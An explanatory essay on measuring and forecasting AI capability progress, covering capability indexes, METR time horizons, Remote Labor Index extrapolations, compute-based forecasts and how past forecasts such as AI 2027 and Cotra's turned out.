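On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, in which models write machine learning code, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
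|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own level well but saturates quickly. WeirdML separates them less sharply but over a much wider range.

The equation uses only differences in ability, so the data can't determine where zero is or how large a point should be. Epoch fixes both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and the scale has no maximum. Because zero is arbitrary, ratios between scores are meaningless. GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 23°C is not 15% hotter than 20°C.

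A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI score. Epoch estimates all abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so new results can move a model's score slightly even if nobody has retested it. Epoch also reports a 90% interval for each model. These intervals describe a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no margin of error because Epoch fixed their scores.

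The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and AI companies' reports. Epoch acknowledges that companies may report only flattering results or train their models towards particular benchmarks. Its own tests and the leaderboards reduce the problem of selective reporting because they include bad results too. But a model trained towards many of the 41 benchmarks would still get too high an ECI score.

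In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores. Epoch said at the index's launch that a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Naam used a similar conversion to estimate that the best model on 1 September 2026 had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. He found large gaps between such estimates and real work inside OpenAI and Google, which is a good reason not to convert ECI points into hours of ordinary work using a formula fitted to METR's clean software tasks.

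### METR's combined index

In METR's November 2026 report, Kinniment and colleagues also use a combined index, the MCI, alongside time horizons. An index can in principle be estimated from models' results alone, without human times. That would be an advantage for METR, since most of the human times for its newest tasks are estimates.

Epoch's index is meant to measure general capability and uses benchmarks from many sources, while METR's report is about abilities that matter for AI research and development. METR's index should therefore be the better guide to whether AI can speed up AI research, and Epoch's to whether models are improving across a wide range of tests. Neither was designed to show how much paid work AI can do. A ten-point gain on one index can't be compared with a ten-point gain on the other, because each has its own zero and unit.

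### Lewis's objection

Combined indexes have become evidence in arguments about how fast AI is improving. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a METR estimate based on Anthropic's AECI scores. An estimate like this assumes that a point gained recently represents as much progress as a point gained earlier. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability justifies that assumption:

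1. A claim about the speed of progress compares the sizes of gains. It therefore needs an interval scale, on which equal distances always stand for equal amounts, as they do in degrees Celsius.
2. As measures of capability, benchmark scores are only ordinal. They can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.
3. Item response theory doesn't discover the missing distances. They come from the curve that researchers choose for converting scores into ability.
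4. People design new benchmarks to suit the latest models, so a change in the trend may come from the tests rather than from the models.

Lewis concludes that these measures can roughly rank models but can't show whether AI is accelerating or "hitting the wall".

To see why the scale matters, suppose the best score on a benchmark is 50% in the first year, 80% in the second and 94% in the third.

| Scale | First gain | Second gain | Progress seems to be |
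|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 | 14 | Slowing down |
| Log-odds | 1.4 | 1.4 | Steady |
| Odds (successes per failure) | 3 | About 12 | Speeding up |

All three rows describe the same results and put the models in the same order.

The data often don't show which curve to use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, compared the usual logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. According to Lewis, the logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line for 86.8%. Yet on the logistic curve, a gain from 80% to 94% is about as large as one from 50% to 80%, while on the straight line it is less than half as large.

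Lewis accepts that switching to another common curve wouldn't change the ECI chart much. Models' ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with their simple ranks, so even a chart of the ranks alone would look similar. He is more worried by the assumption that the benchmarks' curves all have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. Without this assumption, the results determine only the order of the models.

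Some evidence supports the fourth premise, but not much. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress since 2024 on three of four measures. Lewis notes that many new mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks appeared around the same time as the first reasoning models. The benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. He suggests that the new benchmarks made the index favour the reasoning models' strengths, but calls his evidence "far from conclusive". The steeper slopes may simply be a property of the newer benchmarks, which the ECI equation allows for.

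### How far the replies go

Epoch says its scale is linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, though other things people care about may not rise in proportion to ECI points. This reply is weak, because impressiveness is hard to check and the available evidence fits Epoch's claim poorly. The Rosetta Stone paper estimated that the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later gain less impressive. The paper suggests that sparse data on the early models may partly explain this mismatch.

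A better reply is to test how much a finding depends on the scale. For a 1.9-fold acceleration to be an illusion, points gained recently on the index would have to represent only about half as much capability as points gained earlier. Researchers could refit the index with several different curves, or use only benchmarks older than the models being compared. If the acceleration remained, it would be less likely to be an artefact of the scale. This wouldn't fully answer Lewis, because the index would still measure success on benchmark questions rather than capability itself.

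A forecaster can also avoid the problem by using a unit that means something outside the test. Hours of human work are one such unit, but Lewis shows that they are a strange measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured capability, this update would be a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The update looks more reasonable as about 1.3 doublings, but Nguyen and Fithian's results show that doublings aren't all equally hard either. Hours are still useful to an employer who wants to know whether a model can do a four-hour assignment, provided the assignment resembles METR's tasks.

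Lewis thinks money is the least bad unit. The amount customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, even if it doesn't show how much more capable the model is. But prices depend on competition and on how quickly people learn to use a product. They may also fall because AI has succeeded. If a model can make a drawing for $2 that a freelancer used to sell for $200, the price will drop, and revenue from such drawings could fall even as AI does more of the work.

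The share of projects accepted is easier to interpret. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system went from six acceptable projects out of 240 to about 39 in less than a year. Both numbers count the same thing, so we can say that AI can do more than six times as many of these projects. This doesn't mean AI became six times as capable, because a small improvement could raise the share sharply if many projects are just beyond the reach of current models. That sharp rise is what matters when forecasting how much of this work AI will be able to do, and the forecast doesn't require a theory of capability.

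Lewis's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust "AI is improving twice as fast" when the speaker doesn't name a scale. But "ECI scores are rising twice as fast" is still meaningful, and so is a forecast of when a system will complete half of the Remote Labor Index. The forecaster has to choose a scale for the trend line, but can judge that choice by how well it would have predicted later results.

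### A model that is strong in code and weak in design

A single number works best when models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything. Lewis notes that this is broadly true, since AI models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated, much like people's scores on different parts of an IQ test. But the exceptions can matter a lot to someone paying for a particular kind of work.

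Suppose model X has an ability of 160 in coding and 140 in design, while model Y has 150 in both. Every task has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success on coding tasks | 73% | 50% |
| Success on design tasks | 27% | 50% |
| Index if half the tasks are coding | 150 | 150 |
| Index if four-fifths of the tasks are coding | 156 | 150 |
| Success on projects that need both (if independent) | 20% | 25% |

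With an equal mix of tasks, the two models score the same on the index, although a design studio would much prefer Y. With more coding tasks, X moves six points ahead without improving at anything. Y is still the better choice for a project such as a game or an interactive website, which fails if either the code or the design is bad.

Wang and colleagues found that agent benchmarks concentrate heavily on computing, so real indexes probably lean towards X. Some weaknesses may not lower a model's score. As Lewis understands it, the ECI leaves out vision benchmarks for models that can't process images, so a model would lose no points for being unable to check its own drawings.

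Epoch publishes separate indexes for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 might have a mathematics score of 160, which means it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get a low general score despite being very good in their own field.

A separate index for each field needs enough benchmarks in that field, and a benchmark's name may not show which skills it tests. *BenchMIRT*, a method the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, audits benchmarks question by question to find out which capabilities they measure. Although the Remote Labor Index has few design projects, a forecaster will learn more about design work from them than from any general score.

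## Extrapolating a benchmark trend

The best AI system completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. If progress continues at the same pace, AI would complete half of them around January 2027, assuming a constant monthly gain in log-odds, or around March 2028, assuming a constant monthly gain in percentage points.

Forecasters can keep such assumptions visible by working through the same steps each time:

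1. Choose the quantity to forecast, such as the automation rate or the time horizon, and the value that matters.
2. At each date, keep only the best score so far.
3. Fit a curve to those record scores.
4. Add a range that covers the errors in the scores and the doubt about the curve.
5. Hide the newest models, refit the curve and check how well it predicts them.
6. Before the next result arrives, write down which results would sink the forecast.

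The trend uses only the best score so far because a weak new model doesn't reduce what AI can do. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25% on the Remote Labor Index, behind much older systems, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Record scores have a small upward bias, because the highest of several noisy scores is often partly due to luck.

### The Remote Labor Index scores

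The Center for AI Safety gives these results for the systems that scored above 2.5% and for the system that scored highest at launch. The project counts follow from the percentages.

| System | Published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | Before July 2026 | 2.92% | 7 |
| Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
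| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Center now gives Fable 5's score as 15.8%, which matches 38 successes out of 240 projects. In early July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1%. According to The Decoder, evaluators had graded only 218 of the projects when the US government restricted access to the model, and 16.1% of 218 is 35 successes. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. Using 16.1% or 14.6% instead of 15.8% would move the January 2027 forecast by about three weeks at most.

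### Three curves through two points

About eight months separate the launch score from the July score. If t is the number of months since late October 2025, three simple curves pass through both:

- **Straight line:** score = 2.5 + 1.66 × t
- **Exponential:** score = 2.5 × 2^(t/3)
- **Line in log-odds:** ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.66 + 0.249 × t

The third comes from converting both scores to log-odds. A score of 2.5% has log-odds of −3.66 and 15.8% has −1.67, so the gain is 1.99 in eight months, or 0.249 per month. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, so the remaining 1.67 takes 6.7 months at that rate, until late January 2027.

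| Curve | Early December 2026 | Reaches 50% | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 24% | March 2028 | Passes 100% in 2030 |
| Line in log-odds | 39% | January 2027 | Reaches 90% in October 2027 and never passes 100% |
| Exponential | 50% | December 2026 | Passes 100% in March 2027 |

No system can complete more than 100% of the projects, so the exponential has to fail by March 2027 at the latest. It still describes the early scores reasonably well. When p is small, 1 − p is close to one, so the log-odds are close to ln(p) and the two curves nearly coincide. They separate only as scores approach the middle of the scale, where the index has no results yet.

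We can't tell from two points which curve is right. Each curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through any two points, leaving no error to compare. A newer score would have helped a lot, because the three predictions for December 2026 are far apart, but none had been published by early that month.

The score for Opus 4.6 helps a little in choosing between the three curves. If we date it to the model's release in February 2026, the straight line predicts 7.5% and the other two curves predict about 5%. The model actually scored 4.17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.3% to 7.5%, so the straight line is only just compatible with the result. But Opus 4.6 ran in an older set-up than Fable 5. In the July set-up it might have scored 6%, which would fit all three curves.

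A better reason to prefer the line in log-odds is that item response theory implies a steady gain in log-odds if ability improves steadily. A benchmark's score then follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near 0%, fastest in the middle and slowly again near 100%. This assumes that the projects don't fall into a few separate groups. The Center says that AI still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, even when a professional could do so quickly. If many projects depend on a few such skills, the score could stall and then jump when a model acquires them.

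### Testing the forecast and allowing for the new set-up

A forecaster in February 2026 could have used the scores of 2.5% and 4.17% to predict July's result. The straight line would have given about 7%, the line in log-odds 9.5% and the exponential 10%. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, so all three would have been too low.

That is weak evidence of acceleration because the test has almost no power. Six and ten successes are so few that the 95% range for the log-odds prediction runs from about 1% to 48%, so nearly any plausible score would have passed. The changed set-up, with its critic agent, could also explain some of the miss.

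Nobody has rerun the launch systems in the July set-up, so we don't know how much the set-up affected scores. To see how much this could matter, suppose the best system of October 2025 would have completed 5% of the projects with July's tools and budget, twice its actual score.

| Curve | 50% date from published scores | 50% date if the first score were 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | March 2028 | August 2028 |
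| Line in log-odds | January 2027 | May 2027 |
| Exponential | December 2026 | March 2027 |

The adjusted dates are the right forecast for future models if the set-up stays the same. The published scores would give a better forecast if scaffolds and budgets kept improving as they did between October and July, and some of that improvement will probably continue.

Chance variation in the two scores adds more uncertainty. Even if the trend is linear in log-odds and the set-up needs no adjustment, the 95% range for the date of reaching 50% runs from about November 2026 to August 2027. A reasonable central estimate that accounts for all these sources of uncertainty is spring 2027, with a range from the end of 2026 to well into 2028. Giving only "January 2027" as the forecast would greatly overstate its certainty.

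If evaluators would never accept more than 90% of AI deliverables, the log-odds curve would reach 50% only about ten days later. This ceiling would matter a great deal for forecasting when AI will complete 85%.

A score published in early January 2027 could give reason to abandon the forecast. For that date, the line in log-odds predicts 46% and the straight line predicts 26%. After allowing for chance in the old and new scores, the ranges are about 25% to 67% and 16% to 36%, respectively. A score below 25% would therefore be strong evidence against the line in log-odds, and a score above 36% would be strong evidence against the straight line. A score between 25% and 36% would be consistent with both lines. These thresholds apply only if the set-up resembles July's and people grade the work, since the Center's automated judge was far too lenient.

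### Projecting the time horizon

The time horizon has no maximum, so an exponential can continue without becoming impossible. The formula is

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time)

Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would double 3.33 times in twelve months, growing about tenfold to roughly 270 hours in November 2027. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would grow 3.3-fold, to about 89 hours.

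Most of that difference comes from how far back the fitted data go. In METR's January 2026 update, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 but 89 days for models since 2024.

| Doubling time | Source | 27 hours becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend from 2019 | About 89 hours |
| 131 days | January 2026 update, models since 2023 | About 190 hours |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 report | About 270 hours |
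| 89 days | January 2026 update, models since 2024 | About 460 hours |

A trend fitted to a short window responds faster to a real change in pace, but the window contains fewer models, so one unusual release can shift the trend. Even the 131-day doubling time has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. Over a year, that uncertainty alone would turn 27 hours into anything from 130 to 290 hours.

Errors in the current horizon shift forecast dates less than errors in the doubling time do. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would move the date of any milestone by about four months. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 to seven months moves the date of a 167-hour horizon, about a month of full-time work, from September 2027 to June 2028.

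Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows how to build uncertainty into a trend like this. The best measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year implied just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the recent pace might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. She dropped the forecast in March, after METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, because she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed over 100 hours.

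A horizon of 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, far beyond the tasks that METR has timed people on. The projection also assumes that each doubling of the horizon is about as hard for AI as the last, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this was not true between two and 30 minutes.

### Has the trend already bent?

An extrapolation goes wrong when the pace of progress changes, so it helps to test for past changes before projecting. In April 2026 Epoch AI ran such a test on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML.

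Epoch compared eight curves. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to results from a handful of early models, measured its errors on models released over the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. This test favors curves that predict well, because a flexible curve that only fits the old data will tend to have large errors on later models.

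On the first three measures, fitting a separate line to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, gave the best predictions. These models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held when Epoch prepared the data in four ways, including one that prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no external tools, and it has just a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

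The test is good evidence that progress sped up on those three measures, but it doesn't show how fast progress is now. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and their forecasts for the next few years differ widely. All three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch warns that progress may have sped up less on work that can't be checked this way. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of that work, but it has too few scores to run the same test.

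There is also an argument that the faster pace will end. It concerns reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and successful attempts make similar behaviour more likely. AI companies used little of it at first, so they could increase it quickly. Suppose it started at 1% of a company's training compute (the amount of calculation used) and grew tenfold a year while total training compute grew 3.5-fold.

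| Years later | Reinforcement learning's share of compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 67% |

After that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total. If its rapid growth caused the faster progress, the doubling time should gradually move back towards seven months, perhaps during 2026 or 2027. A forecaster who expects the slowdown halfway through the coming year would apply each pace for six months and get about 155 hours for November 2027.

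The arithmetic of shares is sound, but the conclusion depends on how much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning and on nothing else replacing it. The November doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is still close to the fast pace. It is somewhat longer than the 89 days in the January update, but METR changed its tasks in between, so the difference isn't good evidence of a slowdown. The argument allows for a slowdown in 2027, which only results from new models can test.

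### Faster progress at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing research work. If that is right, the trend may keep getting steeper, since better models would speed up the research that produces their successors.

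Outsiders can't fully check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public part of the assessment relies heavily on Anthropic's capability index, on which progress since October 2025 has been about 1.9 times as fast as before.

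Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could support a different reading, in which Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. He argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out. The two readings lead to very different forecasts. Suppose an index used to gain one point a month, but over the past six months it gained 12 points instead of six:

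| Reading | Gain over the next 12 months |
|---|---|
| One jump of six points, then the old pace | 12 points |
| Pace has doubled | 24 points |

A jump brings every later milestone forward by the same six months. If the pace has doubled, the lead over the old trend keeps growing. Results from one new model usually aren't enough to tell the two apart, but results from a series of later models are, which is why the unreleased models matter.

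The finding doesn't justify halving the 3.6-month doubling time, which comes from recent public models and so already includes any acceleration that has reached them. Progress on the index and growth in the time horizon may also speed up by different factors.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes between expecting faster progress in the near term and claiming that progress will keep accelerating by itself. He breaks the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. After seeing METR's result, he thinks the first link is much stronger than he had thought. He changed his view of the second only slightly, because the compute needed for experiments could still become a bottleneck later. Still, a roughly twofold speed-up without such a bottleneck counts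 against the view that extra labour hardly helps when compute is scarce.

This evidence makes a quick return to the seven-month doubling time less likely over the next year. It is much less useful for forecasting progress by 2030, or progress in freelance design work, because it comes from one company's models and mostly concerns AI research.

### Forecasting from compute

Models improve because companies use more compute, better training methods and more research. Extrapolating a trend over time assumes that these inputs will keep growing as before, while a forecast based on the inputs themselves can allow for changes in them.

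Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built such a forecast for METR's time horizon. Their argument has four steps:

1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods.
2. Researchers improve those methods by running experiments, and the compute available for experiments limits how fast they can do so.
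3. Compute for training and for experiments has grown at a steady exponential rate, and so has the time horizon.
4. The horizon's growth rate must therefore be proportional to the growth rate of compute.

This gives the equation

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

where growth means the rate of exponential growth. If compute has been growing fourfold a year and slows to twofold, its exponential growth rate halves, because two doublings a year become one. A 3.6-month doubling time for the horizon would then become 7.2 months, and 27 hours would grow to about 86 hours in a year instead of 270.

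Whitfill and colleagues tested one of the theory's predictions, that within a family of models that share training methods, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. They compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. One shared slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. But they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider the test decisive. It also covers only existing models, so it doesn't show how well the line predicts later ones.

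The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after compute growth slows.

Those dates now look too late. Even if the time horizon doubles every seven months from 27 hours, it reaches a working month in June 2028, around when the slowdown would begin. Compute may still affect later milestones. The second step is a more serious problem because it assumes that AI researchers can't speed up progress without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their model stops being accurate if that happens, and METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that it may have begun.

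### Forecasting from other benchmarks

Compute is also an awkward input because some companies turn it into ability more efficiently than others, and most no longer disclose how much they use. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced compute with models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. They collected results for 77 open models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They then looked for a few weighted averages of the scores that captured most of the differences between models.

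A single average captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%. The first works as a measure of general ability, while the others put more weight on reasoning and programming. Within each family, the general measure rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. The same compute produced different levels of ability in different families.

To predict scores on a harder benchmark, Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that links those scores to the three averages. They used weaker models to fit the curve and stronger ones to test it. For tasks on which models had seemed to improve suddenly, such as unscrambling words, these predictions were much more accurate than predictions from training compute. On two benchmarks for agents, results from weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's score, and programming ability had a large weight in the predictions. However, the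 test set contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

The researchers also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models. The predictions still worked on the tasks shown, including for Llama 3.1 405B, which was much larger than the models used to fit the curves. Publishing the curves first prevented anyone from adjusting them after seeing the new results.

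This method predicts how a model with known scores will do on another test, but not when that model will exist. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) adds the timing by projecting a general measure of ability over time and then converting it into a benchmark score. The paper tries two such measures, the first weighted average from Ruan and colleagues' method and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

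They compared this two-step approach with direct forecasts on 38 models and six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. In each test, they used only earlier models to predict the scores of the best later ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, measured as the root mean square error, which penalises large misses.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
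|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the general average | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Knowing a model's compute barely improved on extrapolating over time. Adding a general measure of ability to the release date cut the error by about a third, perhaps because many benchmarks together give a steadier trend than one. But adding such a measure can also increase the error, as it did with compute and Elo (19.7). These errors come from very few leading models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the ranking of the better methods is uncertain. The errors would probably be larger for forecasts a year or more ahead.

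Pimpale and colleagues then applied the method to agent benchmarks. They used release dates and Elo ratings, which were available for nearly all leading models, even though the general average had done slightly better. For January 2026, they forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available one. They forecast that models would reach 90% in March 2026 with strong scaffolds and in January 2028 with the simple one. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, they expected models to match experts around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

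The same approach could one day forecast the Remote Labor Index. A forecaster would project the Epoch Capabilities Index forward, then use existing models' scores on both indices to convert the projection into an automation rate. The conversion is the weakest step for now, because every Remote Labor Index score except Fable 5's is under 10%, so that one score would largely determine the shape of the curve. Testing a few more models of different strengths in the July set-up would improve the forecast more than finding another way to project general ability.

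## How past forecasts turned out

Forecasters have published predictions of AI benchmark scores since at least 2021, and many of the target dates have now passed. More of these forecasts underestimated progress than overestimated it.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a yes-or-no forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

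Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best score on average by giving the probability they believe.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which the website AI Digest collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people. Three of the questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are:

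| Risk area | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Acting autonomously, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. Most of the error comes from the last question, because forecasters didn't expect models to give non-experts much useful help.

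A benchmark score is a number, so forecasters usually give a median and a range. The range from the 20th to the 80th percentile should contain the result 60% of the time. A standard penalty for such a range is its width plus five times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Suppose two people both give a median of 24 hours for a time horizon:

| Range | Penalty if the result is 27 hours | Penalty if the result is 60 hours |
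|---|---|---|
| 15 to 40 hours | 25 | 25 + 5 × 20 = 125 |
| 22 to 26 hours | 4 + 5 × 1 = 9 | 4 + 5 × 34 = 174 |

Their medians are equally good, but the second person is much more confident. That forecast will score better if the result is close to 24 hours and much worse if it isn't.

### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra gave the wider range in January 2026, as her forecast of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. She had a good record, having come third in the AI Digest survey. In March, after METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours. She also had evidence from outside METR's tests. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game to a new platform, tasks that would take people weeks or months.

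In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. Cotra's January median was about a sixth of a doubling too low, and the result was well inside her range. Her March guess was almost two doublings too high. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 35 hours on 31 December, which is still within her January range.

However, METR had changed its tasks in between, and its figures are hard to reconcile. Working back from 27 hours at the reported pace gives roughly five hours for February, less than half of METR's estimate at the time. The February estimate may have been too high, since its margin of error extended down to 5.3 hours. Alternatively, the new tasks may produce shorter horizons for the same model. In that case, the best model might have reached about 65 hours on the old tasks, above Cotra's January range and closer to her March guess.

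Cotra had anticipated part of this problem. She doubted that METR could create enough similar tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year, and the new task set includes more open-ended work. The January forecast was more accurate by METR's published figures, but those figures can't establish that she was wrong to change her mind.

### Greenblatt expected the pace to slow

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, made the opposite adjustment in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*. He had thought much more reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only two hours and 17 minutes. Horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year. He suspected that pace reflected a single jump when OpenAI released o3, and expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. He also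 lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

Starting from GPT-5's horizon, the different doubling times would have given these forecasts for METR's November report:

| Doubling time | Basis | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Long-run average | About 11 hours |
| 170 days | Greenblatt's expectation | About 16 hours |
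| 135 days | Pace in 2025, as he measured it | About 26 hours |

METR's figure of 27 hours almost matches the last row, although the change of tasks affects this comparison too. Greenblatt expected two-week horizons around the start of 2028. If two weeks means 80 working hours, horizons would reach that length in about May 2027 at the pace METR reported in November.

Greenblatt changed his view in 2026, after two models from late 2025 exceeded his expectations and Opus 4.6 then did so again, as he explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had also seen agents complete software tasks that would take people months or years, including some whose solutions the agents could not have found online. By then he estimated that the doubling time in 2025 was roughly 3.5 months, so the pace had not fallen back after o3.

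### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. It includes many dated figures, which its authors have since checked:

| Prediction | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October | Too fast |
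| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion at OpenAI | Slightly too slow |

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, a development the scenario placed one year in would take about 18 months. *Checking in on AI-2027* was more favourable, finding that the predictions for August 2025, including one for the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, came true in September.

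The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve counts as the forecast. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published. That faster curve, which readers saw in 2025, contained an error.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the overall estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Part of that rise may come from the grading, which no longer included the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, among them the poor one for SWE-bench Verified. Revenue, by contrast, was ahead of the scenario, which gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annualised revenue for September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

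The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also revised its forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5 months. METR's later figure was shorter than either. In August the group gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew how long a time horizon AI would need to replace them.

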